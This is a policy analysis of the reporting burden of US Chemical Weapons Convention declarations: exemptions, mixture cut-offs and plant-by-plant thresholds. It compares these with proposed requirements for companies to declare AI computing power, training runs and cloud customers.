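Other respondents found clear mistakes. The draft required companies to report trade in Schedule 3 chemicals with each country if it exceeded 0.3 tonnes, but also to round their figures to the nearest 10 tonnes, which would have reduced many reportable amounts to zero. Another provision made companies wait a certain number of days after the bureau received a notice, but companies could not know when the bureau had received it. Several respondents found the whole part on UDOCs confusing. The bureau accepted all these criticisms.

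The bureau was much less willing to give up its powers. One respondent wanted to keep records for three years instead of five, but the bureau refused because it could take enforcement action for five years. It also refused to be bound by advice its staff gave by telephone or in person. Companies asked for the right to approve the standing inspection agreements for their sites, but the bureau offered only to consult them. When respondents asked it to define the "national interest" for which the government could disclose trade secrets, it replied that the factors would depend on the circumstances.

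Some of the uncertainty was unavoidable. One respondent wanted the rule to identify every covered chemical by a standard registry number, but some entries in the schedules are families that can contain thousands of compounds, and chemists keep creating new ones.

### Different rules in different countries

Industry associations have complained most persistently that rules differ between countries. A mixture rule sets the concentration below which a scheduled chemical in a mixture need not be declared. In 2007 ICCA reported that these cut-offs ranged from zero to 80 per cent, and that this made more work for global companies buying, making and selling the same product in different countries. *Presentation of Neil Harvey, Cefic and ICCA, at OPCW NGO Forum* repeated the complaint in 2008 and suggested a common worldwide threshold.

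For example, a company might use 30 tonnes a year of a mixture that is 20 per cent thiodiglycol, a chemical used in ink. That is six tonnes of thiodiglycol, six times the declaration threshold. The company would have nothing to declare under the American concentration cut-off of 30 per cent, but it would have to file every year in a country with a cut-off of zero.

American companies had complained about their government's first proposal, which set one cut-off for processing and a stricter one for everything else. In response, the government adopted the single 30 per cent cut-off. The United States was also partly responsible for the wide range of cut-offs that the associations disliked, because Congress had set the one for Schedule 3 mixtures at 80 per cent.

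Different cut-offs also help explain why importing and exporting countries so often report different trade figures. If one government counts a mixture and the other does not, their totals will differ even when both companies have reported correctly. Van Sloten, an industry representative, told governments that workshops and expert meetings had traced the mismatches to national procedures rather than to negligence or false declarations. Van Sloten was defending the industry, but the explanation is believable given how much the rules differ.

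A more serious inequality arises when a government hardly applies the treaty. According to ICCA's 2007 paper, more than half of the member states had not passed the necessary laws, and some UDOC plants remained undeclared as a result. A company that follows the rules then competes with one that has no paperwork or inspections. Van Sloten was still making this complaint in 2018. The OPCW's figures give it some support, since nearly half of the member states had not submitted a declaration for 2024 by the end of March 2026. Many of these states probably have no industry to declare, so the number of companies that escape their duties is unknown.

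### Which plants to inspect

Industry associations changed their minds about how the OPCW should choose UDOC sites. In 2007 ICCA wanted it to concentrate on the sites that posed the greatest risk. By 2018 van Sloten rejected the idea that some sites were more relevant to the treaty than others. He argued that making chemical weapons takes political will, knowledge and resources, and that anyone who has these can convert an existing plant or build a new one.

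Van Sloten weakened this argument by admitting that some sites might be better suited to the purpose than others for engineering and economic reasons, which is the distinction a risk-based method would try to make. His practical objection was stronger. To rank sites by risk, the OPCW would need more information about each one, and UDOC producers would have to fill in longer forms. He also opposed proposals to cover more mixtures and chemicals made by biological processes, which he said would bring in thousands of additional facilities. The associations had reversed their position on risk, but they were clear in 2018 that their priority was for any change to reduce complexity, time or effort.

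Governments have not settled the question either. In 2007 the OPCW introduced a new selection method, which helped bring more inspections to American plants. OPCW (2011) describes it as an interim measure until member states could agree on a permanent one. They replaced it with another interim method, which was still in use in its eleventh year, according to OPCW (2023).

Neither ICCA's 2007 paper nor van Sloten's speech includes a complaint that inspectors return to the same plants too often. Most UDOC producers would have little reason to make that complaint. Companies with Schedule 2 sites would have more, because inspectors visit those sites much more often.

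ICCA complained in 2007 that nobody had properly worked out how sampling should be done. It listed safety, waste disposal and the standard for passing a test as open questions, and wanted flexible procedures that would protect trade secrets. These gaps could cause trouble for a plant that had to provide a sample, but sampling seems to be rare in American industry, and ICCA did not regard the matter as urgent.

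The same paper also described a problem with shared industrial parks. The treaty's drafters assumed that each plant site would have one operator, but many chemical companies now share a park. The park's manager may provide their steam and waste treatment without controlling their plants, so it may not be able to let inspectors in. Either every company files its own declaration, which adds paperwork, or they all sign contracts that authorise the manager to act for them. The Bureau of Industry and Security addresses this at some length in its current advice. A company can draw the boundary of its site around what it controls, but it has to prove with official documents that the boundary is correct.

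The associations' speeches have otherwise been friendly. Mensink (2017), in *Statement Marco Mensink*, told member states that the OPCW had gone from auditor and regulator to partner, and ICCA (2023) promised the industry's "steadfast and continuing support". These speeches suggest that the large associations see no burden worth a public dispute, but diplomatic speeches are poor evidence of what a plant manager thinks of the forms.

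### Harm to users of Schedule 1 chemicals

When the Senate approved the treaty, it required the President to certify to Congress each year that the limits on Schedule 1 chemicals are not significantly harming chemical, biotechnology and pharmaceutical firms. President George W. Bush passed this task to the Commerce Secretary in 2004, and the Commerce Department now asks the public for evidence before it certifies.

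The Bureau of Industry and Security published its inquiry for 2024, *Impact of the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2024), on 9 December and gave firms until 8 January to respond. It asked them to measure any harm from the convention's implementation as well as describe it. Firms could mark trade secrets as confidential, but then had to supply a public version of their response too.

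The notice does not report whether anyone replied to earlier inquiries or what they wrote. A lack of replies would not be surprising, because the American system receives only a handful of Schedule 1 filings a year. The inquiry is also badly suited to finding the harm the Senate had in mind. If the rules led a drug company to abandon a promising compound early, the company would have no sales to lose and little reason to reply. The yearly certificate is therefore weak evidence that the limits do no harm, though the small number of users suggests that any harm is confined to a few firms.

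### Why nobody commented in 2025

The Commerce Department received no comments on its 2025 estimate of the burden, although the Bureau of Industry and Security gave the public 60 days to respond. The lack of comments does not necessarily mean that companies were content.

The comments from 1999 are a reason to doubt that companies' silence about an estimate means they are content with the duties themselves. Respondents made hundreds of criticisms of the rule, but none challenged the bureau's estimate of how many companies it would affect. They cared about what they had to do, not about the government's figures.

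Companies' indifference is easier to explain, because commenting saves each of them little. Suppose a company spends three hours writing a comment that persuades the department to shorten the UDOC form by half an hour. At the department's rate of $56.52 an hour, the comment costs about $170 and saves about $28 a year, so the company would take six years to recover the cost. Every other UDOC producer would save the same half-hour without writing anything. A trade association could split the cost among its members, but the associations have taken their complaints to The Hague, where governments can change the rules for everyone.

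Experience probably matters too, because people who have filed for years know where to find their figures. But a company that found the form seriously burdensome would still have had good reason to write, so the silence suggests that few companies think the yearly paperwork is worth contesting.

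## Which rules and exemptions kept the burden down?

Exempting whole industries probably saved the most work, because a company with nothing to declare fills in no forms and hosts no routine inspections. Other rules limited what counts towards a threshold or let companies report approximate quantities. Most of these savings have a drawback, because the OPCW chooses sites for routine inspection from the declarations and so never picks a plant that declares nothing.

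### Industries left out

Without exceptions, the UDOC class would cover almost everyone who makes a carbon compound in bulk. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Activities Involving Unscheduled Discrete Organic Chemicals (UDOCs)* therefore exempts polymers, products of biological processes, products of oil refining, metal carbides (compounds of only a metal and carbon) and chemicals that are ingredients or by-products of food. It also exempts sites that make only hydrocarbons or explosives. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's 1999 analysis, the industries that benefit include plastics, oil refining, food, wine and beer.

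Some exemptions depend on how a company makes a chemical. A plant that synthesises alcohol from ethylene must declare once its UDOC output passes 200 tonnes, but a distillery can ferment thousands of tonnes of the same alcohol without declaring it. For explosives, the Code of Federal Regulations uses the United Nations hazard classes, so a manufacturer can usually tell from its shipping papers whether a product qualifies.

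Inspectors probably lose little when a brewery or a polyethylene plant is exempt, because its equipment suits one kind of product. Explosives makers must still declare any scheduled chemicals they handle above the thresholds. The biological exemption is more doubtful, since biotechnology plants make a growing range of chemicals. If van Sloten's 2018 warning to the OPCW was right, thousands of plants are undeclared today because of this exemption and the mixture rules, though many of them may be useless for making weapons.

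The Bureau of Export Administration does not apply the biological exemption to scheduled chemicals, so a company that grew more than 100 grams of saxitoxin in a culture would still have to declare it.

The bureau granted the food exemption as a concession to companies that commented on the draft rule. Neither the treaty nor the American law provides for one, but the bureau decided that food plants posed no threat to the treaty's purpose. It refused a similar request to ignore UDOCs in dilute mixtures on the grounds that the treaty does not specifically permit this, which is hard to reconcile with the food exemption. Four respondents had pointed out that a Schedule 3 chemical need not be declared when it makes up less than 80 per cent of a mixture, while the less dangerous UDOCs count at any concentration.

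The Code of Federal Regulations' *Examples of Unscheduled Discrete Organic Chemicals (UDOCs) and UDOC Production* excludes by-products that form incidentally and leave as waste through a chimney or a wastewater plant. Without this exclusion, a paper mill might have to analyse its smoke to find out whether it counted as a chemical producer.

For Schedule 1 chemicals, a company can ignore unavoidable by-products and impurities that make up no more than 0.5 per cent of a mixture. The exempt amount can be large, since 100 tonnes of waste at 0.5 per cent contains 500 kg of the chemical, or 5,000 times the normal declaration threshold. But recovering a warfare agent from such a dilute mixture would be difficult, and treating the plant as a Schedule 1 facility would bring the treaty's strictest inspections to a company that never meant to make the chemical.

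### Counting plant by plant

A plant site can contain several plants, which are separate production units. The Bureau of Export Administration decided that a site must declare a Schedule 2 chemical only if at least one plant exceeds the threshold by itself. Its example is PFIB, a highly toxic gas that forms as waste when companies make ingredients for fluorine-based plastics. The threshold for PFIB is 100 kg a year.

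| | First plant | Second plant | Third plant | Site total | Declared production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site X | 90 kg | 30 kg | 10 kg | 130 kg | Nothing |
| Site Z | 110 kg | 30 kg | 10 kg | 150 kg | 110 kg |

Site X makes more than 100 kg in total, but no single plant there does. Site Z has to declare because one plant makes 110 kg, but its declaration leaves out the 40 kg from the other two. The bureau acknowledged that one could argue for adding the plants together. The treaty requires declarations from sites with "one or more plant(s)" that produced more than 100 kg, which could mean each plant or all of them combined.

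The bureau also applies the threshold separately to each activity. A plant that makes 50 kg of PFIB, processes 50 kg and consumes 50 kg has nothing to declare, although the amounts add up to 150 kg. Inspectors may miss only 50 kg, because the plant could be making, processing and consuming the same 50 kg.

Schedule 3 producers also count output plant by plant, which can decide whether a site is open to inspection. Under the eCFR's *Annual declaration requirements for plant sites that produce a Schedule 3 chemical*, the online edition of the federal rules, a site counts only plants that make more than 30 tonnes. If one plant makes 190 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical and another on the same site makes 25 tonnes, the site declares 190 tonnes, in the 30-to-200-tonne range. It stays below the 200-tonne inspection threshold even though it makes 215 tonnes in total.

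In principle, a company could exploit these rules by spreading its production across several plants. Eleven plants that each made 99 kg of PFIB would declare none of it, although their combined 1,089 kg would exceed the one tonne at which a declared plant becomes open to inspection. Splitting production this way would cost more than filing a declaration, so accidental gaps in the data are more likely than deliberate evasion.

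The bureau saved companies further work by compiling the national totals only from sites and traders above the thresholds, whereas Britain also asks smaller users for figures. Because the American totals leave out small users, the OPCW gets a less complete picture of how much of each chemical the country handles.

### How dilute is too dilute to count?

Mixture rules spare companies from tracing a scheduled chemical through every product that contains a little of it. In an example from the Bureau of Industry and Security, a plant processes 800 kg of pure thiodiglycol a year, along with a mixture that contains another 300 kg. If the mixture is 25 per cent thiodiglycol, the 300 kg does not count, and the plant's total of 800 kg is below the one-tonne threshold. If the mixture is 32 per cent thiodiglycol, the total is 1,100 kg and the site has to declare.

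The government first proposed a cut-off of 30 per cent for processing and 10 per cent for production, consumption, imports and exports. A company with a 20 per cent mixture would have had to count it when using it up in a chemical reaction but not when blending it into ink. After companies objected, the Bureau of Export Administration adopted 30 per cent for all five activities. It agreed that the 10 per cent cut-off would catch customers who posed no risk, and an OPCW survey had found that a uniform 30 per cent was the most common rule in other countries.

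The OPCW's member states did not agree on their own guidelines until 2000 for Schedule 3 chemicals and Schedule 2 precursors, and until 2009 for the three toxic chemicals on Schedule 2: PFIB, the nerve agent amiton and the incapacitating agent BZ. The American rules are still looser than these guidelines for two of the three groups of chemicals.

| Chemicals | Concentration that counts in the United States | Concentration that counts under the OPCW guidelines |
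|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 toxic chemicals | 10% or more (30% until July 2023) | Above 10%, or above 1% if the yearly amount reaches the inspection threshold |
| Schedule 2 precursors | 30% or more | Above 30% |
| Schedule 3 | 80% or more | Above 30% |

The United States took more than 13 years to lower its concentration cut-off for the toxic chemicals, and it could not lower it as far as the OPCW guideline, because the 1998 law that implements the treaty forbids the government to require reports on mixtures containing less than 10 per cent of a Schedule 2 chemical. A plant that made 15 tonnes of a mixture with 8 per cent PFIB, for example, would produce 1.2 tonnes of the gas. The guideline would require a declaration, because 1.2 tonnes is above the inspection threshold, but American law requires none.

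The Bureau of Industry and Security expected its 2023 change to create few new duties, if any. Amiton and BZ count as military goods, so their makers already keep records for the State Department. PFIB comes from plants that already declare UDOCs, but the bureau was too reassuring when it said these plants receive "regular, thorough site inspections". Inspectors rarely visit UDOC sites, and the UDOC form has no question about PFIB.

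The gap is wider for Schedule 3. A plant that makes 1,000 tonnes of a 75 per cent phosgene solution has nothing to declare under the 80 per cent rule, even though the 750 tonnes of phosgene is 25 times the declaration threshold and well above the inspection threshold. The phosgene does not count towards the site's UDOC total either, because the definition of UDOCs excludes scheduled chemicals.

The Bureau of Export Administration defended the American cut-offs by arguing that the exempt mixtures were too dilute to separate economically. That is believable for a 5 per cent mixture but not for a 75 per cent one. Congress chose the 80 per cent figure before the OPCW had any guideline, so the bureau could not lower it on its own authority. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Impact of Reducing the Mixture Concentration Threshold for Commercial Schedule 3 Chemical* (2011) asked companies what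 a move to 30 per cent would cost them. The figure in the eCFR is still 80 per cent fifteen years later.

In 2006, the Bureau of Industry and Security closed one loophole, under which a company could make a chemical at a concentration below the cut-off and then purify it in the same plant. The revised rule treats purification as part of production, so whether the chemical counts depends on its final concentration.

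### Ranges instead of exact amounts

UDOC producers do not name their chemicals, and most of them report output in one of three ranges: under 1,000 tonnes, 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, or above 10,000 tonnes. Sites whose UDOCs contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine have four ranges, because the lowest one is split at 200 tonnes. Companies that only buy, use or trade UDOCs report nothing.

Declaring output in wide ranges saves work mainly when output changes. A site that grows from 1,500 to 9,500 tonnes stays in the same range and can certify that nothing has changed, although this saves only 0.2 hours by the official estimate. A Schedule 2 company, by contrast, has to file again if it plans to exceed its declared amount by 20 per cent.

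This leaves the OPCW unable to see a sixfold increase in output until inspectors visit the site, or to learn anything from the form about what the site makes. For UDOCs this is a fairly good trade-off, because an exact tonnage would reveal little about what the equipment could make. The product's name would be more useful to inspectors, but it is also what a specialty company most wants to keep from competitors.

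### What industry gained in the negotiations

Some of the most valuable limits are in the treaty itself. The Bureau of Export Administration reports that American negotiators, with advice from industry, secured advance notice of inspections, limits on their length and on the number per site each year, and a rule that they cover only what is necessary to check compliance. The treaty also requires the OPCW to request only the information it needs.

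These limits, such as the 24-hour cap on UDOC inspections, still determine much of what a company pays. The bureau was describing its own side's success, though, and it did not estimate what inspections would have cost under the rejected alternatives. It also did not separate industry's ideas from the government's, so its account does not show how much companies changed the text.

Industry also influenced the American rules. The bureau first considered giving companies 30 days to file their initial declarations, but industry representatives asked for 90 and got them. Companies also got an extra 15 days for the annual declaration, which moved the deadline from 13 to 28 February. They had argued that they needed the time more than the government did, because it had computers to compile the figures. The OPCW's own deadline stayed the same, so the extension did not affect its inspectors.

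### Help with filing

After nine companies tried out the forms, officials added clearer definitions and flow charts to the handbook and set up a telephone hotline and an email address for questions, according to the *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms*.

Companies first filed electronically by floppy disk. In 1999 they could fill in the forms on their own computers, but they had to mail the disk with a signed page because the bureau considered the internet too risky for trade secrets. The 2006 rule introduced filing through a secure website, Web-DESI. The department has never measured how much time the website saves.

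Written rulings on whether the treaty covers a chemical probably save more time for the companies that need them. A ruling binds the bureau, so the company doesn't have to pay a lawyer or declare just in case. Unlike exemptions, rulings should improve the inspectors' information, because some companies learn from them that they do have to declare.

The bureau's help in preparing plants may shorten inspections, but the department publishes no comparison of plants that had this help and plants that did not.

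UDOC declarations for the previous year reach the OPCW only at the end of March. Under the original American rules, the government could not tell before then which UDOC sites were still open to inspection, so inspectors could not visit any of them for the first 90 days of the year. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned that if every country had the same gap, it would undermine the treaty's inspections. The Bureau therefore kept sites open to inspection based on their last declaration, and created the "Change in Inspection Status" form so that a site whose output had fallen to 200 tonnes or less could opt out of inspection early.

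The form therefore reduces a burden that the bureau had just created, and few sites can use it. Only two to seven a year would have qualified between 1999 and 2005, and companies filed six in the 2025 count. It may not even save them money. At the worldwide rate of one visit in 32 years, the chance of an inspection in any three months is about 0.8 per cent. Multiplying that by the average inspection cost gives

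0.0078 × $11,928 = about $93,

while the official cost of the form is $288. The comparison is a little unfair to the form, because the site needs most of the same figures for its records anyway. A manager may also gladly pay $288 to rule out a visit at short notice.

### How many companies did the exemptions remove?

Nobody knows which rules and exemptions kept the burden down. The Bureau of Export Administration sorted the excluded companies into six groups, including exempt industries, waste by-products and dilute mixtures, and wrote a formula that subtracts them from all the companies that might have had to declare. It called the financial savings "qualitatively and quantitatively obvious", but gave the size of every group as unknown. It did believe that the exempt industries were a substantial group.

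The bureau did not lower its cost estimate after adding the food exemption and the uniform 30 per cent rule. It assumed that a new duty to report certain changes of plan, which it expected to add 20 declarations a year, would roughly offset the savings. If that was right, the last round of concessions saved only about as much as 20 declarations a year would cost, which is very little when the bureau expected to regulate 2,000 companies.

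Later counts don't show how much the exemptions reduced the number of declarations. The Bureau of Industry and Security recorded 650 declared UDOC sites for 1999, while its predecessor had forecast about 1,800 companies. Exemptions may explain part of that difference, but so may a poor forecast or companies that failed to declare. By 2005 the number had fallen to 554 without any major new exemption, so other causes, such as plant closures, must also affect the count.

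Without the missing numbers, we can't calculate what the exemptions saved together, or how many plants capable of making weapons they left undeclared, but the individual rules are easier to judge. Leaving out breweries and oil refineries saved a great deal of pointless paperwork at little risk. The 80 per cent rule for Schedule 3 is much harder to justify, because it can leave hundreds of tonnes of a listed chemical undeclared, when the official estimate for declaring that chemical is only 2.5 hours per filing.

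## How many companies would have to declare computing power for AI?

Between eight and about 1,800 companies could have to declare computing power for AI, depending on the rule. The eight are the American companies that own or use most of the world's AI computing. The higher number is the US Commerce Department's upper estimate for a 2024 proposal that covered all sellers and resellers of cloud computing. The department's other AI proposal that year would have covered at most 15 companies. By comparison, American companies make about 650 chemical filings a year, and states have declared about 5,500 chemical facilities worldwide.

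### What have people proposed to declare?

Most of the proposals come from researchers who want an international agreement to limit AI development. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes inspectors visiting declared data centres to check that their total computing power stays below an agreed limit. The inspectors could also read activity logs from the chips and examine records of large training runs, the long computations that produce an AI model. States could request challenge inspections, as they can under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

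*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, goes much further. It would move the vast majority of AI chips, and every cluster (a set of interconnected chips) above a small size, into monitored facilities. The draft cites the Chemical Weapons Convention and the 1998 American law that put it into effect. One of its precedents is the Convention's treatment of chemical weapons factories, of which states declared 97 and have destroyed most. That precedent is of very little use for estimating how much a declaration would burden a cloud company, whose position would be closer to that of an ink maker that uses thiodiglycol.

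*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also draws on documents about compliance with the convention and its challenge inspections.

Some proposals would have AI developers, rather than data centre owners, report. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies publish every two weeks how they divide their computing between uses such as serving customers and developing more capable models. An outside auditor would check each disclosure.

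In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report any that trained certain large AI models. In September, its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs the chemical declarations, proposed requiring quarterly reports on very large training runs and computing clusters.

### Owners and users of AI chips

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. A rule requiring chip owners to declare their computing could therefore cover most of the world's total with five declarations.

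Such a rule would miss two of the frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI, and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and the specialised AI cloud company CoreWeave. The other three labs in Epoch's data belong to companies that own chips: Google, Meta and SpaceX, which bought the developer xAI.

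A rule for both owners and users would thus cover eight companies: the five hyperscalers, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. Including CoreWeave would make nine. A rule for the five labs alone would miss much of the world's AI computing, because together they probably used less than half of it at the end of 2025, according to another Epoch AI estimate.

A worldwide list would be longer, since all nine companies are American. Epoch AI attributes a significant minority of AI chips to owners outside its main groups of cloud companies, labs and Chinese customers, but that total does not show how many of these owners are large enough to have to declare.

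Covering both owners and users also means two companies may declare the same chips. Amazon owns the data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, and Anthropic uses it. If Amazon declares the chips it has installed and Anthropic declares the chips it has rented, the two numbers may differ even when both are right. Chemical declarations of imports and exports already have this problem.

### Sites, clusters and training runs

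The count grows quickly if each site must be declared separately. In November 2026 Epoch AI tracked 99 AI data centres with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, the capacity available to the computing equipment. It defines a data centre as one or more buildings near each other, usually within 10 km, with the same hardware owner or operator, which is similar to the chemical treaty's definition of a plant site.

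The 99 leave out many of the world's AI data centres. Epoch AI mainly looks for sites that will reach about 100 megawatts (MW) when complete, with a lower cut-off outside the United States, according to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The 86 sites it tracked in September held an estimated 44 per cent of global AI computing, according to its *AI data centers*.

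The other 56 per cent would fill about 110 more sites of the same average size, but the untracked sites are probably smaller. If they average a tenth of the size, which is only an assumption, there are about 1,100 of them, and a lower threshold could lengthen the list from about a hundred sites to more than a thousand.

| Unit | What the rule would cover | Count | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
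| Company | Largest owners of AI chips | 5 | Independent estimate, end of 2025 |
| Company | Those owners plus the other leading labs | 8 | Count from the same research |
| Company | US companies above the September 2024 thresholds | 0 to 15 | Official estimate |
| Company | US cloud providers and resellers | 25 to 1,837 | Official estimate |
| Site | More than 1,000 MW of IT power | 2 | Independent estimate, November 2026 |
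| Site | About 100 MW when complete | 99 found so far | Independent estimate, November 2026 |
| Site | Any data centre above 5 MW | Hundreds or thousands | Researchers' estimate |
| Cluster | Clusters and supercomputers in Epoch's separate database | Over 500 | Independent count, March 2026 |

The 5 MW row comes from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which argues against requiring every data centre of that size to be declared and for monitoring the chips themselves. More than 80 per cent of data centre power serves purposes other than AI, so most of the declared sites would have no AI chips. Some would run classified government networks, which states would not want to open to inspectors. Such a rule would resemble the treaty's UDOC class, which also covers many sites of little interest.

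The number of sites above a threshold can change fast. In Epoch's ranking of 6 November, only New Carlisle had more than 1,000 MW, and SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis had about 946 MW. Epoch's latest estimate for Colossus 2 is 1,246 MW. The size of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, so a fixed threshold in megawatts would cover more sites each year. The chemical thresholds have stayed fixed, but the number of UDOC filings has fallen.

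The rule would also have to specify whether its threshold applies to a site's IT power or its total power. Cooling and other equipment add 20 to 50 per cent to IT power. A data centre with 90 MW of IT power therefore needs 108 to 135 MW in total, and a 100 MW threshold would cover it only if it applied to total power.

A rule for clusters needs to specify the arithmetic precision at which computing speed is measured. The September 2024 proposal covered clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, connected by networks faster than 300 gigabits per second. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and twice as many in less precise 8-bit arithmetic. The threshold is therefore about 100,000 of these chips at 16-bit precision or 50,000 at 8-bit, and the proposal did not specify which precision to use.

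Microsoft's data centre in Atlanta has computing power equal to about 769,000 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic. If one fast network connects all its chips, it is a single cluster with about 15 times the threshold. If the operator divided it into 16 clusters, each equal to about 48,000 H100s, with slower links between them, the operator would have nothing to declare. This resembles the American chemical rule that counts production plant by plant. Dividing the data centre this way would make it much worse for one huge training run but would matter less for answering customers' questions, which a smaller group of chips can do.

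The proposed threshold for training runs was 10²⁶ operations in total. A cluster exactly at the other threshold, 10²⁰ operations per second, would need 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = one million seconds, or 11.6 days, to reach that total at its theoretical maximum speed. At a more realistic 40 per cent of the maximum, it would need about 29 days. A company that built one declarable cluster could therefore carry out anywhere from zero to several declarable training runs on it each year.

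### The proposal on models and clusters

The September 2024 proposal (Federal Register, 2024) would have applied to any company that planned to pass either threshold within six months. The company would have had to email the bureau every quarter. The bureau would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct incomplete answers, and seven days to respond to requests for clarification. A company with nothing left to report would still have had to confirm this for seven more quarters.

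The bureau estimated the total burden for all respondents at 5,000 hours a year. If 15 companies shared the work equally, each would spend about 333 hours, more than 60 times the official estimate for a UDOC declaration. By the official estimates, the 15 companies together would spend more time than the whole American chemical industry spends on its declarations.

| Official estimate | Responses or respondents | Total hours | Average hours |
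|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical declarations, per year (2025) | 704 responses | 3,698 | 5.3 |
| AI models and clusters, per year (September 2024) | Up to 15 companies | 5,000 | At least 333 |
| Identifying cloud customers, starting up (January 2024) | 897 companies | 245,229 | 274 |
| Identifying cloud customers, updates and certificates per year (January 2024) | 929 companies | 84,494 | 91 |

The 5,000 hours are of limited use for comparison because the notice does not divide them between tasks or explain where they come from. The bureau also thought there might be no companies above the thresholds. If there were only five and the total stayed the same, each would need 1,000 hours.

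The AI questions were also much broader than the chemical ones, which don't cover how a company tests its products. AI companies would have had to report their training plans, their protection against cyberattacks, who held the finished models, and the results of tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

A declaration limited to computing power would probably take much less time. Suppose each quarterly report took 11.9 hours, the official estimate for a Schedule 2 chemical declaration. For 15 companies, that would be

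15 × 4 × 11.9 = 714 hours a year,

or a seventh of the official estimate. The figure is only illustrative, but most of the 5,000 hours were probably for the questions about models and safety.

CCIA (2024), a trade association of computer and communications companies, commented that quarterly reports would be too heavy a burden and asked for one or two a year, with 60 days to answer questions. It added that quarterly reports would also burden the bureau, whose staff would have to review a lot of information quickly. Reporting once a year would mainly save companies from updating their answers. They would still have to answer the same questions about each model, so their work would not necessarily fall by three quarters.

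The proposal was based on President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. No final rule seems to have followed. But the bureau had already sent AI developers a mandatory survey in January 2024, so some companies did report this kind of information at least once.

### The proposal on cloud customers

The January 2024 proposal, also in the Federal Register (2024), would have applied much more widely because it had no size threshold for cloud companies. Every American provider of "infrastructure as a service" (rented computing, storage or networks), including resellers, would have had to set up a programme to identify its foreign customers and certify the programme every year.

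The department estimated the yearly cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million. The high estimate is 634 times the low one, mostly because the department did not know how many companies it was regulating. The low estimate assumed that 20 of 25 companies would have to do the work, and the high estimate assumed 1,837 companies, a 92-fold difference. The average cost per company differed only about sevenfold, from $13,500 to $93,500.

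The department's estimate of yearly hours uses 929 respondents. That figure is the midpoint between 20 and 1,837, not a count of companies, so it is less precise than it looks. The early forecasts of chemical declarations had the same weakness, and they turned out too high.

The department allowed only 20 minutes for a report on a foreign customer's training run. Like the 18 minutes that a typist needed for a chemical declaration, this estimate probably leaves out the work of gathering the information. A cloud company first has to find out what its customer is doing with the rented chips. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, objected that the proposal ignored how much customer information companies can actually access. It also complained that the definition of the covered services had no coherent scope, and that companies could not tell what would count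 as a satisfactory identification programme.

Reviewing a report would have taken the government much longer than the official estimate for writing one. The department assumed that two officials would each spend ten hours on each of 500 notifications a year. At its hourly rate of $102.30, that comes to about $1,023,000, but the notice gives a total of $409,200, which would pay for only four hours per official on each notification.

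No final rule seems to have followed this proposal either. The duty to report AI training came from the revoked order, but the duty to identify customers came from a January 2021 order. A March 2026 notice still lists the 2021 order among presidents' steps against foreign cyberattacks (Federal Register, 2026), so the duty to identify customers could return.

The government has since regulated some cloud customers through chip licensing. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, data centres need a licence for advanced chips if they provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). To comply, operators will have to know who some of their customers are, even if no one asks them for a declaration.

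### Does a short list mean a light burden?

A short list makes some things easier. Many chemical companies had to find out whether the treaty covered their products, but few companies would be unsure whether they owned 50,000 advanced AI chips. Officials could also telephone every company on the list and test the declaration form with all of them before using it.

The largest companies, which can build data centres the size of a power station, could easily afford the work. At $118 an hour, the rate the department used for a manager in the January proposal, 333 hours a year would cost about $39,000. That expense matters more to smaller companies, which is why the threshold is so important.

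The January proposal had no threshold, and the department estimated that designing an identification programme would take 80 hours and cost $9,440 for a company of any size. That is almost 1 per cent of revenue for a reseller with sales of $1 million, but trivial for any of the four large providers that, by the department's account, dominate the market. About 99 per cent of the roughly 1,800 telecommunications resellers counted in the high estimate have fewer than 500 employees, although the department did not know how many sell cloud computing.

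The department decided against exempting small companies because criminals could move to a small provider. That argument is reasonable for a rule against cyberattacks, which need little computing, but much weaker for a rule about the largest training runs, because a small reseller does not have enough chips for one.

Each company's figures are harder to keep secret when only a few companies declare. Suppose five cloud companies together own 10 million chips and the government publishes only that total. A company that owns 3 million knows that its four rivals own 7 million. If it has good estimates for three of them, it can work out the fourth by subtraction. A chemical company cannot work out a rival's figure this way when the total covers several hundred UDOC filings.

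The harm from this would depend on what the total measures. Epoch already publishes the locations and approximate sizes of the largest data centres, using satellite images and building permits. But it expects only about 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It puts OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW, so the true value could easily be anywhere from about 590 to 1,150 MW. A rival would learn more than that from an exact declaration, but almost nothing new from a wide range like the ones on the UDOC form.

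Companies guard information about how they use their chips more closely. Labs usually keep the computing behind their models secret for competitive reasons. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that publishing some of the company's figures had a downside, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. The disclosures that Dean and Larsen propose would reveal more, since rivals could see every two weeks whether a lab had moved computing from serving customers to research.

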